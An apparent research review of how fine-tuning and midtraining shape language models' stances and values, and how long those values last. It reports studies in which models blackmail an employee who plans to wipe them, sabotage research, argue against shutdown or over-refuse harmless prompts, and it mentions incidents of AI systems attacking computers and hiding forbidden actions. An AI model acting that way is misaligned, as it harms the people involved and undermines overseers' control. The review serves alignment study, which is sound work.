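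The pre-trained model ranked the fine-tuned model's top token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often words like "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", while the facts in the answer mostly came from tokens on which the two models agreed. The models differed less as the reply went on.

The researchers then made pre-trained models behave like assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example exchanges before the user's question. In their evaluation, strong pre-trained models with this prompt matched or beat the fine-tuned assistants Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

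The 77.7% figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because the pre-trained model always continued from the fine-tuned model's words. If each token independently had a 77.7% chance of being the pre-trained model's top-ranked token, the two models would write the same first 20 tokens only $0.777^{20} \approx 0.6\%$ of the time.

Counting the tokens that fine-tuning changes is also a poor way to measure changes in values. If someone asks for help forging a signature, one model may begin its reply with "Sure" and another with "Sorry". After that word, the pre-trained model may easily predict the rest of either reply. The measured difference in a 100-token reply could therefore be 1%, even though one model helps with the forgery and the other refuses. Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers among the "stylistic" tokens. That is reasonable in a study of where factual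 knowledge comes from, but using the same classification to test for changes in values would assume that refusals are only a matter of style.

### Fluent and wrong

Style can also mislead the people or models that judge the replies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly taken from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

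The model trained to imitate ChatGPT had mostly learned its style. With more training data, the share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitating model did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training. But broad imitation lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of factual questions from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When the researchers instead trained the same model on about 6,000 AI-written examples resembling the test questions, its score rose to 27.

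The imitating models' replies also became less toxic, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues treat this as part of ChatGPT's style, but a user who gets a refusal instead of an insult may reasonably see that as a change in behaviour.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found an even larger gap between style and ability. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked school maths problems. The first copy got 14.7% of new problems right and the second got 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the answers with LIMA's instructions, chose the first copy's 84.4% of the time.

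They also fine-tuned models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. In maths and multi-step reasoning, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This may explain why the LIMA team saw no benefit from up to 16 times as much data in one experiment. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness, and may have responded mainly to the style that the model learned first.

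A model can learn style and reasoning at different stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on only eight examples, each a three-line sum with a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning on real maths problems then raised its accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when they started from thousands of correct worked solutions and 35% with no supervised fine-tuning. The model had learned how to lay out an answer from the eight wrong sums, and it learned the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

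That result probably depends on having answers that can be checked. If a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on cruel replies and then tries to correct it with reinforcement learning, there is no answer key for kindness. Someone has to judge which replies to reward, and the previous experiments show that a judge can reward tone rather than kindness.

### A small change to describe

Part of the dispute over the hypothesis is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a length. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define

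$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the weights $\theta$ of a given model. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. On this definition, the hypothesis holds that a pre-trained model makes many hard tasks possible with short programs.

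Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so the researchers looked for short ones that did. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered maths, translation and following instructions. Reaching a pre-trained model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

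This answers part of the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model's steady improvement with more examples doesn't show that the change takes a lot of information to describe. But a change that is short by this definition can still be important. The instruction "Always oppose immigration" is 25 characters long and could alter a model's position in thousands of replies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety.

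Pre-training data includes arguments for both sides of most public disputes. A pre-trained model needs no new knowledge to support or oppose immigration, so fine-tuning may change its stance merely by making one kind of reply more likely. The superficial alignment hypothesis could be right that the model's knowledge comes from pre-training, and the change in stance could still matter a great deal to users.

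### Looking inside the layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. If fine-tuning changed only the model's wording, most of the change might be in the last few layers, just before the model selects the next token.

The layers that fine-tuning changes most are not necessarily the ones where training does the most good. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of Mistral and of the OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, a measure of similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. But when they fine-tuned only the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 37.5% of maths problems, compared with 28% when they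 spread the training over all layers. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers worked worse.

Whether a test finds a change can depend on the measure too. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of a small Gemma model on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The model's raw internal activity hardly changed direction, with a similarity of at least 0.96 before and after training. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into a small number of active features, which people can often interpret. For the refusal task, similarity in a late layer was 0.98 by the raw measure and 0.71 by the features. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, which learned its features from the model before this training and may describe the new version less well.

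Chopra also reports that safety training affects earlier layers more than other training does, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests largely on which directions of change switched unusually many features on or off. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the late layer most, as the other tasks did. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show what the first round of fine-tuning does to a pre-trained model.

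The most useful of these studies separates what a model represents internally from what it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six pre-trained models and their post-trained versions on German texts, some written by people and some by AI. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could tell the two kinds apart well. The models' answers did not reliably distinguish them and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average.

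Post-training had the opposite effect on another task. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement containing a negation was true, but several pre-trained models failed to use this information when they answered. Post-training corrected their answers. In the two models for which Laubrock had copies from each stage of training, the change on the authorship task arose during supervised fine-tuning and depended on the early layers, so it wasn't a change of wording made late in the model's computation.

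Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages reversed. A small amount of training can evidently change how a model uses what it already represents, and the effect can differ in a setting the training didn't cover. These were factual judgements, however, and values may not work the same way.

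Studies disagree about which layers of a model encode values. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports that probes for basic human values performed poorly in the early layers of a Llama model, and that altering the final layers made its writing less fluent. The paper suggests that values emerge in the middle layers and wording later. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports features related to authority as early as layer 3 of one Qwen model, but in a larger Qwen model the match with moral concepts rises sharply only at layer 39. Finding a moral concept inside a model also doesn't show whether its replies will follow that concept, since writing an unfair reply also requires the concept of fairness.

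### Measuring positions during training

Lin suggests checking the effect of fine-tuning more directly by comparing a model's behaviour with and without it, while leaving any external filters unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues made this comparison for stances in *Value Drifts* and repeated it throughout training.

The researchers started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. GPT-4o rewrote these as natural questions, and software grouped them by meaning. The researchers kept 11 topics on which people's values differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and removed purely factual questions. They drew 50 questions per topic, 550 in all. One of them was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

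Each saved copy of each model wrote five replies to every question, for a total of 2,750 replies per copy. GPT-4o estimated the stance of each reply, and these estimates gave the model's value $v_\theta(T)$ on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 replies.

The team measured the size of a change in stance $s$ between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$, as

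$$M_s = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s.$$

It also recorded how much of the training had passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest value.

Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38, almost entirely within the first 9% of training. The batch size and number of examples suggest that the team saved its first copy of the model at about that point, so the change may have happened even sooner. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15, so the opposed share must have fallen by about 0.16.

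The models had moved towards their training data. When the researchers classified relevant examples from each dataset, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a position on immigration. The fine-tuned models did no worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the shift. Bhatia and colleagues also point to later work on Google's Gemini, which found that supervised fine-tuning plays a similar role in safety behaviour.

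### Why preference data changed little

After supervised fine-tuning, the team applied preference optimisation using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Models wrote the replies in both. The most direct of the three methods they tried, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

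Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training. $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose both replies support immigration but the preferred one is clearer. Making supportive replies more likely in general would raise both terms by a similar amount and barely change the loss, while making clear replies more likely would lower it, so the model learns clarity. Most pairs in both datasets likewise differed more in tone or length than in stance.

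The resulting changes are a little too large to call minimal, as Bhatia and colleagues do. With UltraFeedback, one method raised support for immigration by 0.18, about half the size of WildChat's effect on neutrality, and support for action on climate change by 0.27.

To find out what preference optimisation can do with a clear signal, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive replies as preferred in one experiment and the opposing replies in the other. The table shows the results for the Llama model previously fine-tuned on WildChat.

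| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Each figure is the change in the share of the preferred stance. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) stops widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred reply and the other once it is large enough.

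The researchers conclude that DPO moves a model only partway toward a preferred stance that goes against its earlier training. The immigration results fit that conclusion, but on abortion DPO turned an almost entirely neutral model into one that took whichever side it was shown. Differences between the methods may also reflect the learning rate, which was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two.

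Other values may be harder to change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that prompting barely changed how much importance models gave to tradition, and that some values were also hard to change with fine-tuning that updated only some of a model's parameters. The paper concludes that changing these values would require a new round of pre-training, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the failure of lighter methods.

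### Is a neutral reply a position?

WildChat's effect is large, but the model may mostly have learned to refuse. The team examined 500 neutral examples from the dataset and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If the model's new neutral replies split the same way, refusals would account for about 0.24 of the 0.38 increase and balanced discussions for 0.14. A model that has learned to say it has no opinion on immigration may still favour one side when it summarises a debate or drafts a policy.

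Alpaca's effect is better evidence of a change in position, because support replaced opposition and the neutral share stayed the same. But the model could have learned to express approval of whatever a question is about. One way to check is to ask each question in two opposite forms, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants and whether it should admit fewer. A model with a consistent position would answer yes to one and no to the other.

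The judge is also a model, and GPT-4o and Gemini could both make the same mistake even when they agree. Some topics are hard to label. Training the Llama model to prefer replies that opposed racism raised the "oppose" share by 0.15, but it also raised the "support" share by 0.18. A Qwen model showed a similar pattern. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o sometimes labelled support for fighting racism as support for racism. Immigration and abortion are easier to label, so this problem probably affects the main results less.

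Models wrote nearly all the replies in WildChat and Alpaca, so neither dataset is human-human conversation. The results show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model the stance of the replies it is trained on, and the same should happen when people write those replies. Baheti and colleagues' experiment with human-written Reddit replies supports this, because training on safe, neutral replies made the model agree with offensive comments less often.

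Researchers could use the same 550 questions to test a model before and after fine-tuning it on PersonaChat or recorded calls. The model's stances might stay the same, because such conversations contain few positions to copy, or they might drift towards the user's view, because the conversations contain a lot of friendly agreement.

### Bias that direct questions miss

A model that declines to give an opinion about a group may still treat its members differently. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, with a method based on psychology's implicit association test, which infers people's associations from how they sort words, without asking for their opinions. They gave models two names typical of different groups, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and had the models put one of the names next to each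 word. They also had the models make decisions about people, such as which of two candidates should get which job. Eight models trained to avoid open prejudice still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models for bias using dialect, which is a less obvious clue to a person's group than a name. They showed models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers. The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict its speakers in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' associations were much more positive.

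In the dialect study, GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback, openly expressed more favourable stereotypes than GPT-3, but its prejudice against the dialect had not clearly declined. The two models differ in other ways, so feedback may not be the only cause. Both studies used models that newer ones have long since replaced, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current assistants. A developer could easily repeat the tests before and after fine-tuning a model on a set of conversations. If the model's replies became less toxic but it still gave Julia the housework and Ben the office, the developer would have good reason to think that the training had mainly changed its style.

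## Testing whether values carry over and last

Testing a model only in situations like those in its training data doesn't show whether it has learned a value or a habit. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chats in which one friend talks another out of petty revenge, such as telling her brother's boss that he drinks. If the model then gives good advice in similar chats, it may have learned something about fairness, or only how such chats usually end. To learn more, the developer can test the model in a situation that the training data didn't cover. For example, the developer might have it manage a company's email and come across gossip about the person who plans to replace the model.

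The developer can also train the model further on something unrelated, such as maths, and then repeat the test. If the model misbehaved in a share $m_0$ of trials before it trained on the chats, $m_1$ afterwards and $m_2$ after the later training, then the share of the improvement lost is

$$\frac{m_2 - m_1}{m_0 - m_1}.$$

A model that goes from 50% to 10% and then back up to 30% has lost half of it.

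AI models wrote the training text in nearly all recent experiments of this kind, so the experiments are better evidence about fine-tuning in general than about fine-tuning on human conversations.

### Good conduct, with and without reasons

Anthropic tests for what it calls agentic misalignment by having a model work as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation, where it can protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. In one scenario, the model reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

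In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would stop misbehaviour. Their starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They began with data very close to the test. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI agent could achieve a strong goal by acting unethically, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent didn't do so. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

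The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new replies, the model more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, which it had tended not to mention in the earlier ones. Training on the best set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

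The most efficient data, which looked least like the test, consisted of ordinary chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the model answered thoughtfully, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
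|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| An AI agent behaves well in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The last column gives percentages of trials.

The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. The audit result matters more, because training a model on scenarios close to a test can stop the test from revealing misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

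### Are the reasons responsible?

The better datasets differed in more than the reasons they included, so the improvement may not have come from the reasons. Some of the extra instructions were for the model to follow rules and leave important decisions to humans, so the replies may have been more cautious as well as better explained. The advice data went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. The rewriting probably improved the reasons, but it could equally have improved the advice itself.

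De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea with a much simpler habit. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths solutions that ended with the answer in a box, then asked it unrelated questions, such as what gift to buy. It boxed 10.3% of its answers to these questions. When each training solution also contained a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. It stayed that high even when the boxed answers didn't count towards the loss, so the stated policy was enough to teach the habit.

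However, a sentence unrelated to boxes ("This is one question from a larger set of problems") raised the figure to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and none had an effect close to that of the real reason. Still, an experiment that compares replies with and without reasons could overstate how much the content of the reasons contributes.

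They also trained small models to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. Both traits were stronger in new situations when the training replies explicitly included the reasons for them than when the replies included only ordinary practical reasons. Explaining a value can evidently help it carry over, whether the value is good or bad.

### From AI-written advice to human advice

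Claude wrote both sides of the advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The results show that training on a few million tokens of conversation can change how a model acts in a very different setting. Conversations between people may not have the same effect, but the results suggest which ones to try. Recordings of people advising each other, such as the Danish radio panel's discussions, contain many dilemmas and reasons, while PersonaChat contains few dilemmas and even fewer reasons.

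Human advice would probably be less consistent than Anthropic's data. Rewriting every reply to fit one document made the most difference in that data, and people don't share such a document. The crowdworkers who wrote rules for the Moral Integrity Corpus sometimes contradicted each other about the same answer. A developer could have editors revise human advice to fit one document, but the result would be less like natural conversation.

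Human writing also differs from the text a model would produce itself, and training on it may harm the model's other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the small Qwen model being trained rewrite the reasoning in the same set of replies. Qwen lost more of its ability to answer hard science questions when it trained on GPT-4.1's version. A newer Claude model's version did similar damage, but a larger Qwen model's did not, so the author's similarity to the trained model seems to matter more than the author's ability. GPT-4.1's version did produce stronger traits. Human-written replies might likewise teach a value well but damage other abilities, though the experiment didn't include any.

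### What the model read beforehand

The same conversations can be consistent with several different values. PersonaChat's friendly exchanges, for example, would fit a speaker who cares about other people, one who wants to be liked, or one who is paid to keep chatting. A model trained on them could learn any of these motives, or only the friendly style.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can determine which value it learns from the fine-tuning data. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different sets of AI-written documents, then fine-tuned both on the same AI-written chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by fondness for American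 culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and then the chats.

The team then used the method against agentic misalignment. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions with AI-written answers, so it was much simpler than the test, in which the model uses tools to work through a company's email.

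| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

All figures are percentages of trials with misbehaviour. How much the documents helped depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With enough examples of written-out reasoning, Qwen3's misbehaviour rate came close to zero without any documents.

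Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the principles. They started from five rules and either explained the values behind each rule or added many detailed sub-rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better at stopping a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

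A larger experiment at OpenAI, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), was much less successful. Researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 AI-written documents in which fictional AIs behaved either well or badly, then gave them reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models differed as expected. In more realistic chats, the models trained on good AIs usually behaved about as well as those trained on bad ones. In tests with agents, neither differed significantly from a model trained without such documents.

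The negative result doesn't refute Anthropic's findings, because the two experiments differed in their documents, models and later training. The results also depend on the choice of test. The stories about good AIs helped on only a few of OpenAI's chat tests, including one about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. They might have found a smaller effect if they had used only OpenAI's other tests.

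### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

Most assistants go through a long period of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so the earlier stage may not determine how the finished model behaves. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026). They gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models on moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

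The models with only supervised fine-tuning gave results very similar to those of the released models. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The result fits what *Value Drifts* found for stances. But the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pre-training, since both versions of each model had been pre-trained and fine-tuned.

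If a bad trait comes from the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In a follow-up from the same month, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, Google DeepMind found that this often doesn't work. The team studied three traits of Gemini:

- It expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.
- It doubted that the year was really 2026 when it summarised documents from that year.
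- It resorted to blackmail in a version of Anthropic's scenario.

To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and changed only which AI model had written the replies. When trained on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash still doubted the date and blackmailed people. It largely stopped doing both when trained on the replies Olmo's developers had used, which came from two other models. Replies from two further models had a similar effect. But the distress fell when the prompts changed, and didn't depend much on which model wrote the replies.

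The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. The doubts about the date appeared when the team used Gemini's replies for these prompts and the other models' replies for the rest, and disappeared when it did the reverse. But the doubts remained when the team dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's replies for the rest. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

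One possible explanation is that a model fills gaps in its training data by predicting how the author of the remaining replies would behave. If everything else sounds like Gemini, the student may act like Gemini on the missing topics too. Another possible explanation is that the filter missed examples with milder versions of the trait. A replacement reply works better under either explanation because it gives the model an example of what to do instead.

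This is a reason for caution about cleaning up human conversations by deleting the bad ones, as the collectors of Blended Skill Talk did with flagged chats. It may work better to have someone write a better reply to the same message, as crowdworkers did for ProsocialDialog and users did for CAiRE. That suggestion extrapolates from the Gemini experiments, which only replaced one model's replies with another's. Deletion can work at an earlier stage, as it did when Xu and colleagues removed toxic Reddit comments before pre-training.

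### Too narrow or too broad

Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

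Lindsey's statement is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it deserves weight because it comes from the company that published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier. The statement is compatible with that paper. Kutasov and colleagues found data whose effects carried over after trying a good deal of data whose effects didn't, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

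One of their results shows that a learned value can be narrow. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that the model reverted to what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, when the character had another name. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

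Narrow failures may be easier to correct when researchers know what they are looking for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence about problems that nobody has yet learned to measure.

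Training can also carry over too broadly. The warm replies that made models less accurate are one example. Another is *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), in which Le, Williams-King and colleagues trained a Llama model to agree or disagree with 66 statements based on personality questionnaires, such as "I choose words with care". During training, they disturbed the model's internal activity to push it towards the wrong answer, so that it learned to resist. The training included no mention of harmful requests, but the model's rate of wrong responses to such requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. When they reversed the answers, the model became easier to attack in most tests, so the content of the statements mattered.

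The trained model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, though it did well on ordinary harmless requests. Testing it only on harmful requests would not have revealed this excessive caution, so tests of whether a value carries over should include cases where the value gives no reason to object.

### Why later training might undo a value

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned behaviour is fragile because the fine-tuning data is so small. Their argument treats the model as a way to compress text, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. According to their theorem, when a little new data arrives, the model gives up its fit to small datasets much faster than its fit to large ones:

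$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{small}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{large}}}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_{\text{large}}|}{|D_{\text{small}}|}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how badly the model compresses a dataset, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to the small dataset, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more, and call the property elasticity.

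The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption the researchers name as the main weakness of their theory. The theorem is better understood as a reason to expect fragility than as a way to predict how much a given model will forget.

In one set of experiments, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier and later copies on each other's replies. Training the later copy back towards the earlier one gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pre-training. However, some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the later copy had already passed through the earlier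 one's state, which may be enough to make returning to it easier.

Other experiments tested how quickly good behaviour disappears. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 human-written positive film reviews or AI-written safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training.

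This design tests deliberate reversal, since the later data teaches the opposite of the earlier data. It is more relevant to someone trying to remove a model's safety training than to a developer fine-tuning the model on maths. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and attributes the loss of alignment mostly to examples whose target replies differ sharply from what the aligned model would have written. If so, even harmless later data could weaken alignment when its replies are unlike the model's own.

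### Persistence in practice

Ordinary training can weaken a model's value without opposing it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model to care about animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs, all written by AI models. They then fine-tuned both versions on instructions unrelated to animals. Another AI model scored the two versions' answers to 26 questions about situations that affect animals.

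| Unrelated examples in later training | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

All figures are percentages. The documents began with a lead of 36 points, and after 5,000 unrelated examples nothing significant remained of it.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version trained on documents saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The right-hand column also shows an odd result, with unrelated training raising the score by 11 points. The test may reward well-constructed answers as well as compassion, in which case the scores after later training overstate how much of the value remained. In another experiment, though, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, both before and after later fine-tuning, even though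 the animal documents never mentioned people.

De la Fuente and Conmy ran a similar test on two of the Qwen3 models from *Model Spec Midtraining*. They continued training each model on ordinary instructions paired with Qwen3's own answers. The model that had learned its values from fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of its improvement in agentic misalignment, while the one first trained on the explanatory documents lost up to 39%. Both models got better at science questions, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have missed the loss. The gap between the models is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers ran the test only once per model.

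Kutasov and colleagues report that values lasted better. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution and on good replies, then put them through reinforcement learning. These versions kept their lead over an ordinary model throughout. But the reinforcement learning also trained the models to be harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Training only for ability is a harder test, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that fine-tuning on worked reasoning can make a model better at reasoning but less safe.

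A partial remedy is to mix the model's own answers to ordinary questions into the values training from the start. When de la Fuente and Conmy did this with Qwen3, the model kept both its good behaviour and most of its scientific ability. When they instead trained it on those answers afterwards, its ability recovered but its good behaviour eroded. A Claude model's answers to the same questions didn't restore the ability. A developer with a collection of human conversations could try mixing them with the model's own answers instead of training on each in turn. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning.
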